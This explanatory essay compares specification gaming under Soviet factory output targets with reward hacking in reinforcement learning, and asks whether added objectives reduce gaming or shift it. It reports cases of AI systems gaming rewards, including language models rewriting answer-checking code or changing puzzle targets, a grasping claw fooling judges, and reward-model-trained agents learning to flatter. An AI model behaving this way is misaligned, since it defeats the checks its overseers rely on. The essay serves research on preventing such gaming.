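# Does adding more objectives reduce specification gaming or move it elsewhere?

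## Plan targets for factories and rewards for learning agents

Specification gaming is scoring well on a stated objective in a way its designer did not intend. It can happen wherever people reward a number that stands in for what they want. Soviet planners rewarded such numbers on a large scale when they gave factories output targets and paid managers for meeting them. Artificial intelligence developers do the same when they train programs by giving them points for good behaviour, and their papers usually call the problem reward hacking. Both groups have tried similar repairs, such as adding another measure, changing how much each one counts, or imposing a limit. These repairs may reduce gaming overall or only shift it to something nobody has measured yet.

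In *On Improving Industrial Management* (1965), a speech to the Communist Party's Central Committee, Soviet premier Aleksei Kosygin complained that enterprises quite often made poor goods that consumers did not want and that stayed unsold. Planners at the time judged an enterprise chiefly by gross output, the total value of what it produced, including unfinished goods and bought-in materials, so a factory making unsellable goods could still count as having fulfilled its plan. Kosygin named no factory, but examples were easy to find. The year before, NZPA-Reuter's *Troubles Come Out In The Russian Wash* had relayed a Russian economic newspaper's complaint that clothes were lying on shop shelves because they were so badly made.

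The best-known case in AI is a boat race, one of 26 stories that Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected in *AI Finds A Way*. In 2016 researchers trained a program to play CoastRunners, a video game in which the player is supposed to finish a course ahead of the other boats. The game also gives points for hitting targets along the way, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well the boat raced. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but on average it scored 20 per cent higher than human players.

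Nobody falsified anything in either case. The factory did make the goods, and the boat did hit the targets.

### From Gosplan to the factory

The Soviet economy had no market to match production to demand, so officials did this through a national plan. The CIA's *Management of the Soviet Industrial Enterprise* (1956) describes the chain of command in the mid-1950s. The Party Presidium, better known as the Politburo, chose the priorities, and the Council of Ministers, in effect the government, approved the annual plan. Gosplan, the State Planning Committee, turned the priorities into figures for each branch of industry and reviewed the drafts that came back. From 1955, a separate commission handled the short-term plans. Each ministry ran one branch of industry, mostly through chief directorates, each in charge of a group of enterprises making, say, cement or combine harvesters. The enterprise,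 at the bottom of the chain, was usually a single factory under one director. *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2009) notes that the production target a factory received was usually a sum in rubles at fixed prices.

The ministry's figures normally arrived in March or April of the year before. The factory sent back a detailed draft around June, higher officials revised it over the summer, and the whole national plan was due at the Council of Ministers by 10 October. Ratification gave it the force of law. In practice, many factories worked well into the new year without a final plan. The CIA analysts described the drafting as a tug-of-war, with directors holding out for targets they thought they could meet and planners pressing for the most the plant could produce. Directors often lost, and by the count of Nikolai Bulganin, a Soviet premier, between 31 and 40 per cent of enterprises missed their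 annual plans in each year from 1951 to 1954.

The enterprise's annual plan had seven parts, which covered production, use of capacity, technical development, labour, materials, production cost and finance. For peat enterprises it ran to 79 forms. For some figures, such as output, more was better. Others were ceilings on the materials and fuel the factory could use, the number of workers it could employ and the total wages it could pay. The ceiling on wages was called the wage fund.

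A director could not give all of this equal attention, and his superiors did not expect him to. The targets that mattered were the success indicators, by which superiors judged and paid an enterprise and its managers. Before the reform Kosygin was proposing, the main indicator was gross output. In *Soviet Planning* (1982), Kushnirsky, who had worked at a Gosplan research institute, points out that gross output included unfinished goods, so an enterprise could reach its target while finishing few products and piling up half-made ones.

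### Bonuses and careers

Superiors judged managers at every level mainly by whether they fulfilled the plan. The ministry awarded the bonuses of a plant's director, chief engineer and other senior staff. Its own plan was made up of its factories' plans, so the officials awarding the bonuses also needed the factories' figures to show that the plans had been fulfilled. The CIA analysts thought that superiors would overlook many irregularities if a director fulfilled the plan.

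Chapman (1977) explains that before 1965 most bonuses came out of a factory's wage fund, whose size depended on output. For each percentage point by which a factory beat its output plan, the fund could grow by 0.6 to 0.9 per cent, depending on the industry. A factory with a wage fund of a million rubles that beat its plan by 5 per cent could thus pay out an extra 30,000 to 45,000 rubles. If it fell short, the fund shrank. Under the 1965 reform, salaried staff drew their bonuses mainly from a separate bonus fund, which the enterprise filled from its profits.

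According to the encyclopedia entry *Enterprise, Soviet*, planners paid managers large bonuses for meeting output targets but based those targets on what the enterprise had already achieved. A very good year could therefore lead to a harder plan.

Granick (1978), in *Economic Innovation and Economic Management*, argues that careers gave directors a stronger material incentive than bonuses in the 1930s. Bonuses made up only 4 per cent of the pay of managerial and professional staff in heavy industry in the autumn of 1934. The share was 11 per cent for industry by 1940, and two or three times that during and just after the war. In the branches of heavy industry for which Granick had figures, a quarter to a third of directors in 1934 and 1936 had held their post for less than a year. Among directors who changed jobs between January 1934 and March 1937, and whose next post he could trace, 39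 per cent moved down in rank. With that much movement, a director's lifetime earnings depended far more on what his superiors thought of him than on one year's bonus. Granick's model covers only material incentives and leaves out patriotism, medals and party spirit, which he admits is unrealistic, so it cannot show how much directors cared about them. Bonuses and promotion both depended heavily on the plan.

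### How reinforcement learning works

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated factory or a conversation. At each step it receives an observation and takes an action, and from time to time it receives a number called a reward. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that gets a positive reward for putting a mug in the sink and a negative one for breaking it.

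An agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, whose many adjustable numbers determine what the agent does in each situation. Training starts from a policy that may act more or less at random. The training program lets the agent act, adds up the rewards and adjusts the network to make actions that led to more reward more likely. It repeats this cycle, often millions of times. The aim is a policy that collects as much reward as possible over the long run, so a small loss now can be worth taking for a larger gain later.

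Developers first train language models to predict huge quantities of text, then use reinforcement learning to improve skills such as mathematics and programming. In the second stage, the model is the policy and the text it writes is the action. The reward might be 1 if the code passes its tests and 0 if it fails.

The word "reward" can mislead newcomers to reinforcement learning. A Soviet factory director knew what his bonus was for and could decide it was not worth the effort. In reinforcement learning, the training algorithm uses the reward to change the agent's policy. Policies that earn more reward tend to displace those that earn less, whether or not the agent has any idea what its designers wanted.

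### Why the reward is nearly always a proxy

The true objective is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone can measure it. Training usually rewards a proxy, which is a measured quantity used in place of the true objective. One reason for using a proxy is that an agent may achieve the true objective too rarely to learn from it. In NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, a player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom of a maze and carrying it back to the surface. A program can easily detect a win, but an untrained agent almost never wins, so rewarding wins alone would teach it nothing. Researchers therefore tend to reward the game score, which goes up when the player kills monsters, collects gold or descends a level. In a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring agents stayed near the top of the dungeon and killed monsters over and over.

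Planners had a similar difficulty. They wanted goods that the economy could use, but usefulness only became clear later, when customers used the goods, while factories could report gross output every month.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Harrison (2002), in *Economic Growth and Slowdown*, considers Soviet production statistics a strong illustration, because officials used the same figures to steer enterprises and to judge their success, and the enterprises' responses distorted the figures. This problem can arise whenever a proxy measure ranks two ways of behaving in the opposite order from the true objective, which is roughly how theorists define a hackable reward.

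The other common reason for using a proxy is that nobody can write down the true objective. People can recognise a polite reply, for example, but cannot give a formula for politeness. In such cases developers often collect human judgements and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. Its output serves as the reward.

A typical reward model starts from comparisons. A person looks at two samples of the agent's behaviour, perhaps two short video clips or two answers to the same question, and picks the better one. The reward model gives each sample a score. In the usual set-up, the probability that the person prefers sample A to sample B is

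1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

so equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means a chance of about 73 per cent. Training adjusts the model until these predicted choices fit the real ones as closely as possible. After that it can score any number of samples that no person has looked at.

This puts the reward two steps away from the true objective, since the model can mispredict the judges and the judges can be wrong. Researchers encountered the second problem in a 2017 experiment in which a robot claw was supposed to learn to grasp objects. The judges saw the scene from a single camera angle, and the claw learned to place itself between the camera and the object, where it appeared to be holding the object.

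### Three ways to repair a proxy

When the people in charge discover gaming, they can replace the measure, but more often they repair it by adding an objective, changing the weights of the existing ones, or setting a hard limit.

Adding an objective and changing the weights are both changes to one formula. Suppose r1, r2 and so on up to rk are separate scores, and w1 to wk are weights that fix how much each score counts. The composite reward is then the weighted sum

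R = w1·r1 + w2·r2 + ... + wk·rk

For the boat race, a designer might give 10 points for finishing and 1 point for each target hit. Adding an objective adds a term to the score, which can have a negative weight, such as minus 2 for every crash. Changing the weights keeps the same terms. In an invented example, a boat that finishes and hits 5 targets scores 15 under the original weights, while a boat that circles the lagoon and hits 40 targets scores 40. If the designer raises the weight on finishing from 10 to 100, the totals become 105 and 40, so racing scores higher than circling.

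A hard limit is a condition that the agent or the factory must meet whatever its other scores are. The technical literature calls it a constraint and writes it in the form

maximise r subject to c ≤ d

where r is the score to push up, c is a quantity to keep down and d is the most that c may reach. A textile mill might have to make as much cloth as possible (r) on a wage bill (c) of at most 200,000 rubles (d).

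A weighted sum allows compensation, which means making up for failure on one measured objective with success on another. The boat can crash repeatedly and still score well if it hits enough targets between crashes. A hard limit doesn't allow this, at least on paper. A factory with a wage bill of 210,000 rubles has exceeded its limit however much cloth it produces.

A developer who combines several scores into one reward has to choose the weights explicitly, because training requires a single number, whereas Soviet planners could leave the weights vague. According to Granick, managers' bonuses in the 1930s depended in theory on how the enterprise did against its plan as a whole, with no stated weights for the indicators. A director had to guess which indicators his superiors would care about most when reviewing his record, and the safe guess was gross output.

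## How to tell less gaming from gaming that has moved

A repair reduces specification gaming if it leaves a smaller loss on the true objective. The loss is the gap between what the agent could have achieved by that objective and what it did achieve. If J(π) is the value of a policy π by the true objective, and π* is the best policy available, then

loss = J(π*) − J(π)

The best policy is usually unknown, so researchers who can compute the true objective often train a second agent directly on it and use that agent's score as the benchmark.

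Gaming is displaced when the same repair reduces one kind of gaming and increases another. Suppose planners reward a textile mill for metres of cloth, the mill weaves flimsy cloth, and the planners add a target for weight per metre. The mill might then skimp on dye, so that the colour washes out, if nobody measures how well it lasts. If weight counts for more than cost, the mill might use extra yarn and miss its cost target, which is another measured objective. It might weigh the cloth wet, which corrupts the measurement. Or the director might blame worn-out looms to get a lower weight target, which moves the gaming to how the target is set.

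A repair can displace gaming and reduce it at the same time. If the flimsy cloth cost customers 100,000 rubles a year and the bad dye now costs them 30,000, they are better off. If the bad dye costs them 150,000, the planners have made things worse, even though every metre now has the right weight.

Language models can game a measurement or a target too. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle that required combining given numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. Each model could edit both the file containing the puzzle and the file containing the program that checked its answer. Training rewarded answers that passed the check. One model learned to rewrite the checking program to approve every answer, and another learned to change the target to a number it could already reach.

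### Why a fall in the known exploit proves neither

The exploit that prompted a repair is the easiest thing to count afterward. That count can fall because the agent now does the intended task, games something else, or has stopped doing anything useful.

Khalifa and colleagues could tell less gaming from gaming that had moved because they also checked answers against the original puzzle, which gave them a true score. They tried several fixes on a model that cheated on about 96 per cent of the puzzles. Each fix brought cheating below 20 per cent, but the true scores varied far more. When the prompt strictly forbade changes to the tests, the share of puzzles solved fell to zero. Counting only the cheating would have made that prompt look like a success. With a milder warning, the share solved settled near 40 per cent. Penalties for cheating let the true score recover and keep rising. The best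 result, about 78 per cent, came from removing the cheating examples from the data the model had imitated before reinforcement learning began.

A count of gaming also depends on what the counter looks for. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) built automatic detectors for six categories of hacking and reported fixes that cut its frequency by up to 54.6 per cent. In 2,156 training episodes labelled by experts, the detectors caught 81.7 per cent of the hacking. For another 13,091 episodes without expert labels, the researchers counted an episode as hacking when at least three of the six detectors agreed, a method they acknowledge is circular. If a fix pushed an agent into a kind of gaming that the detectors missed, the measured frequency would still fall.

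Developers often patch the environment or the reward as new hacks appear, and *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) lists this among the existing mitigations. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) compares the usual result to whack-a-mole, because each fix tends to lead to new gaming along a dimension nobody was monitoring.

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) automated that cycle in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They trained a language model to write plans that would score well under simulated regulations, such as the rules on drug patents or airline tickets. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the system added a written patch to the rules, and any later plan that broke a patch earned nothing. They ran this for 100 rounds in five environments, and the model kept finding loopholes to the end. Many later plans used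 the same underlying trick, reworded to comply with the patches.

This is good evidence that patching can move gaming around for a long time, but it does not show that patching failed to reduce it. The reward pushed the model away from every loophole already patched, so some movement was built into the design. The study counted loopholes but did not measure the harm they would do. The best scores came early, and many later plans scored low, so the number of loopholes could keep growing while each new one did less damage.

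### What makes a reward hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, A and B, that they rank in opposite orders:

proxy(A) > proxy(B), but true(A) < true(B)

An agent that moves from B to A raises its score and does worse by the true objective.

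Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Say each clean room is worth 1 point to the owner. A reward that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen, is not hackable if the robot either cleans or skips each room, because no choice of rooms earns more reward than another while being worse for the owner. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning only the attic earns 1 point and cleaning only the other two rooms earns none, although the owner would prefer the two rooms.

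The main theorem covers agents that can also act at random, for example by cleaning the attic on nine days out of ten. Across all such policies, if the true reward is not the same for every policy, a proxy that distinguishes between policies is either hackable or ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. Even the reward for the attic and bedroom is now hackable. A robot that cleans only the attic, every day, averages 1 point on the proxy and 1 on the owner's true reward. A robot that cleans the attic nine days in ten and the kitchen every day averages 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward.

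Roughly, this happens because both scores are weighted sums of how often the agent does each thing. Unless the two sets of weights agree, some small change in behaviour will raise one sum and lower the other. Skalse and colleagues show that the result holds even among policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy.

The theorem means that adding an objective cannot make a composite reward unhackable unless the new total ranks every policy correctly. That condition is very strict, and a reward that fails it may still do little or no harm. Suppose the robot's designer adds 0.9 points for cleaning the kitchen, slightly less than a clean kitchen is worth to the owner. The reward is still hackable, but the robot that maximises it cleans all three rooms and the owner loses nothing. Whether gaming has been reduced depends on how much the owner loses, which hackability doesn't measure because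 it is a yes-or-no property.

Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". Under it, a policy with a low proxy score and a high true value counts as much as one with a high proxy score and a low true value, although training on the proxy is unlikely to find the first kind. They suggest an approximate version that would ignore small differences in true value. They also stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to produce hacking.

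Skalse and colleagues also proved that if the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that the theorem needs to exclude a degenerate case. It also extends the impossibility result to world models, which are an agent's predictions of how its environment will respond. An agent with a perfect reward can still go wrong if its world model leads it to rank two policies in the wrong order.

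Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) considered the 2022 definition too restrictive and proposed a more practical one in *Correlated Proxies*. They start from a base policy, such as typical human driving. They call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward in the situations the base policy reaches. They define reward hacking as what happens when an agent trained on that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

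In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars on a motorway earn reward for the average speed of traffic, while the true objective is short commutes. Among human drivers, faster traffic goes with shorter commutes. The trained cars learned to block the on-ramp, which kept the motorway fast but left other drivers stuck on the ramp. The researchers' fix was to add a penalty for straying from the base policy. This table gives the true reward in three of their simulations, with the best version of the fix in each. Less negative is better.

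| Simulation | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with repair | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic lockdowns | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

The repair greatly reduced the loss in traffic and insulin dosing. In the pandemic simulation, it ended reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it, since the agent now beat the base policy. But the repair closed only about a fifth of the gap between the base policy and the agent trained on the true reward. These are best-case figures, because the researchers used the true reward to choose the penalty's strength, which a designer normally cannot do.

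### A cleaning robot with two exploits

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) uses a five-by-five grid with four dirty cells and a bin, which is small enough that one can account for every piece of dirt. In each 40-step episode, a robot can move, vacuum up the dirt in its cell or cover it with a rug. The robot can carry only one piece at a time and empties its load by vacuuming at the bin.

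The true objective is the number of pieces of dirt delivered to the bin. The proxy is the reading of a cheap sensor that counts the cells that don't look dirty. The count excludes the bin, so the reading starts at 20 and can reach 24. The robot can exploit the proxy by covering dirt or by picking it up and never delivering it, since covering dirt and picking it up each raise the reading by one.

Before training anything, Osei wrote two policies by hand and ran them on 20 random layouts. One always covered dirt and the other always took it to the bin. The sensor averaged 24.0 for the first and 23.9 for the second, while deliveries averaged 0 and 3.6.

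The repair is a penalty on what Osei calls cost. The robot incurs a cost of 1 each time it covers dirt, and another 1 if it is still carrying dirt when the episode ends. Training then rewards

change in sensor reading − 2 × cost

plus small hints for moving towards dirt or the bin. Setting the hints aside, a piece of dirt under a rug is now worth 1 − 2 = −1 to the robot and a delivered piece is worth 1.

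If "proxy" means the total rise in the sensor reading over an episode, each piece of dirt adds to the totals as follows:

| What the robot does with the dirt | Proxy | True | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Picks it up and delivers it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Picks it up and never delivers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Leaves it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the proxy equals the true score plus the cost. The same must therefore hold for the whole episode:

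proxy = true + cost

The cost is exactly the amount by which the proxy overstates the robot's work. It is not the whole loss, because a robot that does nothing has a cost of zero. With four pieces of dirt, the loss is

4 − true = (4 − proxy) + cost

which is the dirt the robot ignored plus the dirt it gamed.

Osei reports these results for the final policies:

| | Before the fix | After the fix |
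|---|---|---|
| Final sensor reading | 23 | 23 |
| Dirt covered | 2 | 0 |
| Dirt delivered | 0 | 2 |
| Total proxy | 2 | 3 |
| Total cost | 2 | 1 |

Deliveries rose from zero to two, so the loss fell from 4 to 2. This is a reduction by the definition above, but the final sensor reading did not show it.

It is harder to tell whether any gaming moved. The repaired robot covered nothing but still had a cost of 1, so by the identity it must have picked up one piece of dirt and never delivered it. This conflicts with Osei's description of the final policy as free of abandoned dirt. If the unrepaired robot's total cost of 2 came entirely from its two covers, abandonment rose from zero to one, and a little gaming may have moved from the rug to the robot's own container. It is equally possible that the robot was slow and ran out of time.

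The figures for the unrepaired robot are also slightly inconsistent. A final reading of 23 means three cells had changed since the start, but the totals account for only two. If the reading is right, the robot probably left one piece undelivered before the fix as well, which would mean the gaming had not moved.

The two robots also differed in more than the penalty. The unrepaired robot trained for 500 episodes and the repaired one for 800. Osei gave the repaired robot 20 recorded episodes of honest cleaning, which made up half of every training batch, and mentions nothing similar for the unrepaired one. These demonstrations seem to matter a great deal. In an earlier version of the method, newer experience overwrote them in memory, and the robot's true score fell back towards that of the unrepaired robot. So the penalty may not have been enough by itself. Measuring its contribution would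 require training a robot with the demonstrations and all 800 episodes but no penalty.

Even a clean comparison would cover one layout and four pieces of dirt. The identity also depends on a penalty written by someone who knew both exploits. Suppose the robot could also push dirt under the bin, where the sensor can't see it, and did this u times. The identity would become

proxy = true + cost + u

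and the robot could bring its cost to zero while delivering nothing. Reward designers can seldom be sure that u is zero. Osei also shows that a hard limit of K on the cost would guarantee a true score of at least the proxy minus K, but did not train a robot that way, and an unlisted exploit would break that guarantee too.

### What a good test needs

A good test of a repair measures the true objective from outside the training process, before and after the repair, with the same amount of optimisation each time. For the mill, this would mean using evidence from people who wore the cloth, since the mill could game its own reports. Economists' multitask models predict that effort will shift towards whatever is rewarded. The test would detect such a shift as worse clothes, even if nobody had measured the dye.

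A measure used to check for gaming has to stay out of the reward, because once it is included it becomes another proxy that can be gamed. In their language-model experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. In their other simulations, they had used an agent trained on the true reward as a benchmark, but they did not do so here because they found that enough optimisation could hack the large model too.

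*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating language models, recommends stating the number of independent runs, the rule for what counts as an exploit, and whether the model could inspect the tests or scoring code. It also recommends checking whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed.

It matters that the original and repaired agents are compared after equal optimisation, because gaming can appear late. The true score may rise with the proxy for much of training, then fall sharply while the proxy keeps rising. A repaired agent that has trained for less time, or learned more slowly, may seem not to game its objective only because it has not yet found the next exploit. Both agents are therefore worth training well past the point where the repair first seems to work.

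In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) corrected faulty rewards using comparisons between pairs of behaviours. They simulated these comparisons from the true reward, then used the same true reward to judge the resulting agents. The repair worked well in simulations of traffic, pandemic lockdowns and insulin dosing. When they trained new agents on the repaired rewards for longer, the true score held steady or improved in the traffic and pandemic simulations but eventually got worse in insulin dosing.

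## The economic theory of paying for some tasks and not others

Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, developed the standard economic model of how workers shift their effort when they are paid for only part of a job. They wanted to explain why so many employees receive a fixed wage even when their employer could measure some of their output well. Earlier models treated a job as a single task, so they described only how hard a worker would try. Holmström and Milgrom modeled how a worker would divide effort among several tasks.

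One of their examples was a dispute over paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to concentrate on the basic skills that standardised tests measure and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing.

### How a bonus for one task affects another

Suppose a teacher spends some hours on basic skills and some on higher-order thinking. Only the basic skills show up in test scores, so the school can pay

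wage = salary + α × test score

where α is the bonus per point. The teacher keeps adding hours of test preparation until one more hour is as much of a burden as the bonus makes it worth. An extra hour on thinking skills earns nothing, so the teacher stops as soon as it becomes a burden at all.

The effect of the bonus depends on whether the tasks compete. If an hour of test preparation leaves the teacher with less energy for thinking skills, a higher bonus produces more test preparation and less of the other. When the test is perfectly accurate, the best bonus is

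α = B1 − B2 × (C12 / C22)

Here B1 is what the school gains from one more hour on basic skills, and B2 is what it gains from one more hour on thinking skills. The ratio C12 / C22 comes from the teacher's cost of effort and gives the hours of thinking skills lost for each hour added to basic skills. Suppose an hour of basic skills is worth $10 to the school, an hour of thinking skills is worth $16, and each extra hour on basic skills displaces half an hour of thinking skills. The best bonus is then $10 − ($16 × 0.5) = $2, a fifth of what the hour of basic skills is worth.

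If thinking skills were worth more than $20 an hour, the formula would give a negative bonus. If the two kinds of teaching helped each other, C12 would be negative and the best bonus would be more than $10. So the model predicts displacement only when the tasks compete for the same time or energy.

Holmström and Milgrom also considered an extreme case in which every task draws on the same pool of attention. They assumed people are happy to work up to a point without extra pay. A builder renovating a house might willingly put in 40 hours for a fixed price and not mind how he divides them, so the homeowner can ask for a sensible mix of speed and attention to detail. Suppose the homeowner can measure only the completion date, and the job is worthless if nobody attends to detail. Any bonus for finishing on time, however small, makes an hour on speed pay better than an hour on detail. The builder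 then puts every hour into speed, and the homeowner gets nothing of value. The best contract is therefore a fixed price, even though the completion date is easy to measure.

That sudden collapse depends on the builder being completely indifferent between tasks. A builder with some professional pride would ignore a small bonus, but a larger one would still shift his effort toward the task that earns it. The neglect of innovation in Soviet industry fits this pattern.

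Holmström and Milgrom found some support for their model in how companies pay people. Fast-food franchisees typically paid the chain at most 10 per cent of sales and kept the rest, while managers of company-owned restaurants, doing almost the same job, usually got no explicit bonus for sales or profit. A franchisee owns the business and so bears the loss if it runs down, but a strong sales bonus could draw a salaried manager's attention away from anything that benefits the restaurant later. In the electronics industry, the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales staff was how hard it was to measure each person's sales. Both patterns fit the model, though neither directly tests whether workers shift their effort when a bonus changes.

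In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) described two ways an employer can encourage quality. The employer can pay for whatever measure of quality exists, however poor, or pay less for quantity, so that workers lose less by taking care. When quantity and quality compete for the same time, workers will ignore quality, even with a bonus for it, unless an hour spent on it pays as well as an hour spent on quantity. If the quality measure is very noisy, a large bonus for it makes pay depend heavily on luck, so the employer may have to cut the bonuses for both quality and quantity.

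Employers can also split the tasks between workers, paying one a strong bonus for the easily measured work and another a fixed wage for the rest. Or they can forbid competing activities, such as personal phone calls. Holmström and Milgrom expected such bans to be most common where performance is hard to measure.

### Measures that also reward useless work

A measure can also count things that the employer doesn't want. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) showed that pay based on such a measure generally fails to produce the best effort, even if the worker doesn't mind risk. The value lost depends on how closely the measure is related to the employer's objective.

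Holmström illustrates this with Wells Fargo, a bank that strongly rewarded branch managers for selling additional products to existing customers. As the targets got tougher, some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The accounts raised measured performance but brought the bank only $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties.

The simplest version of the model has two activities, real work and manipulation. The measure adds them together, but only real work has any value. Suppose that each activity costs the worker half the square of the effort put into it, and that the employer pays α per unit of measured output. The worker then does α units of each activity. Since the real work is worth α and the two activities together cost α², the net gain is

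α − α²

The net gain is largest at α = 1/2, where it equals 0.25. If the employer pays the full value of each measured unit (α = 1), real work doubles but the net gain falls to zero, because manipulation cancels out the gain from the real work. An employer who could reward real work alone would get a net gain of 0.5, so the best bonus based on this measure achieves only half of what is possible.

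More generally, in this version of the model the best achievable share is cos²θ, where θ is the angle between the measure's weights and those of the employer's objective. The measure weights real work and manipulation (1, 1), while the employer's objective weights them (1, 0). The angle is therefore 45 degrees, which gives the one half above. The share would be 1 if the two sets of weights pointed in the same direction and 0 if they were at right angles.

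### The case for adding measures

Suppose the employer introduces an audit that counts the manipulation accurately. The audit count alone doesn't measure real work, but subtracting it from the original measure leaves exactly the real work. Paying for that difference produces the full gain of 0.5. Two flawed measures can therefore be combined into a perfect one if some weighted sum of them matches the true objective. In 1994, the accounting economists Feltham and Xie analysed how combining several measures can reduce both this kind of distortion and the worker's exposure to luck.

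An older result gives a more general reason to add measures. In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmström (1979) proved that when an employer already pays for results, an additional signal is valuable if and only if it carries information about the worker's effort that the results don't already contain. Economists call this the informativeness principle.

Holmström's example is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine keeps running. Suppose the employer can also find out whether the part that failed was one the repairman looks after. If it wasn't, the breakdown is weaker evidence about his work, and he should be paid more than if his own part had failed at the same point. Even a very noisy signal helps if it costs nothing to collect and use, because the employer can give it a small enough weight in setting pay that it improves incentives while adding almost no risk. *The informativeness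 principle without the first-order approach* (2018) gives a new condition for cases where Holmström's mathematical method may not work.

The best reward using two measures can't be worse than the best reward using one, because the designer can always give the second measure a weight of zero. If adding a measure makes things worse, the designer has chosen the wrong weights.

These arguments show that an extra measure can help, but they don't guarantee that it will. The worker in Holmström's 1979 model has only one kind of effort, so no other task can be neglected. Holmström also noted that an informative signal may not help an employer limited to a simple pay formula, such as a linear one. AI developers often face this limit because a composite reward is usually a weighted sum. The zero-weight argument also assumes the designer can recognise the best weights, which is difficult when nobody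 can measure the true objective.

### From employees to AI

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, by Jiacheng Wang and Jinbin Huang, applies the multitask model to AI systems. Effort becomes the finite computation that an agent can spend on a task, and pay becomes the reward. The argument rests on five assumptions, which Wang and Huang call axioms:

- The quality of the agent's work has at least two dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity.
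- The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than there are.
- The agent responds to the evaluation.
- The agent has a fixed budget of effort.
- The number of dimensions grows roughly with the square of the number of tools the agent can use, because each pair of tools may interact.

Wang and Huang then describe the agent as if it were maximising a weighted total of the qualities. They call these weights effective weights. For each quality that the evaluation measures,

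effective weight = λ × reward weight + (1 − λ) × true weight

and for each quality it doesn't measure,

effective weight = (1 − λ) × true weight

The true weight is how much the designer values the quality. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour, rather than aims the agent has absorbed from its designers. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing the agent's behaviour with and without evaluation.

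The first four assumptions imply that the agent will never put more than the ideal effort into an unmeasured quality, and will usually put in less. The total value of its work therefore falls short of the best possible. The proof uses the ratio of effective weight to true weight, called the distortion index. This index equals 1 − λ for every unmeasured quality and is always higher for measured ones, so effort shifts towards the measured qualities.

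The index could be more useful for AI than for employees, because a developer can calculate how a reward model's score responds to changes in an answer, while an employer can rarely work out how a supervisor's opinion responds to each aspect of someone's work. The developer can then predict before deployment which qualities the agent will overdo. For example, if human judges find it hard to tell a pleasing answer from a correct one, a reward model trained on their ratings may give too much weight to pleasing the user, and the agent will learn to flatter.

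### A worked example with three qualities

In this example, correctness, clarity and security are equally valuable qualities of a coding assistant's work. Each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, so returns diminish. The assistant has 3 units of effort, λ is 0.8, and the reward gives a weight of 1 to each quality it measures. A measured quality then has an effective weight of 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, and an unmeasured one has 0.2.

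With square roots, the assistant does best by its effective weights when the level of each quality is proportional to its weight. That gives these results:

| What the reward measures | Correctness | Clarity | Security | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.33 |
| Correctness and clarity | 1.21 | 1.21 | 0.24 | 2.67 |
| All three | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
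| Correctness, and clarity with weight 5 | 0.40 | 1.68 | 0.08 | 2.16 |

The assistant can achieve at most 3, so rewarding correctness alone loses 0.67. Adding clarity to the reward cuts the total loss to 0.33 but shifts some of it onto security, which is still unmeasured and falls from 0.33 to 0.24.

If the designer gives clarity a weight above about 3.2, the total is lower than if clarity were left out. At a weight of 5, the total falls to 2.16. If the weight on correctness stays at 1, the best weight for clarity is about 0.83. This is slightly less than clarity is worth, because rewarding it more strongly takes more effort away from security.

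The value of an extra measure also depends on λ. If λ were 0.5, rewarding correctness alone would already give a total of 2.83, and adding clarity would raise it to only 2.89. An assistant that shares more of its designer's aims needs less measuring. Wang and Huang describe better evaluation and better absorption of the designer's aims as complements, meaning each makes the other more valuable, but in this example they are substitutes.

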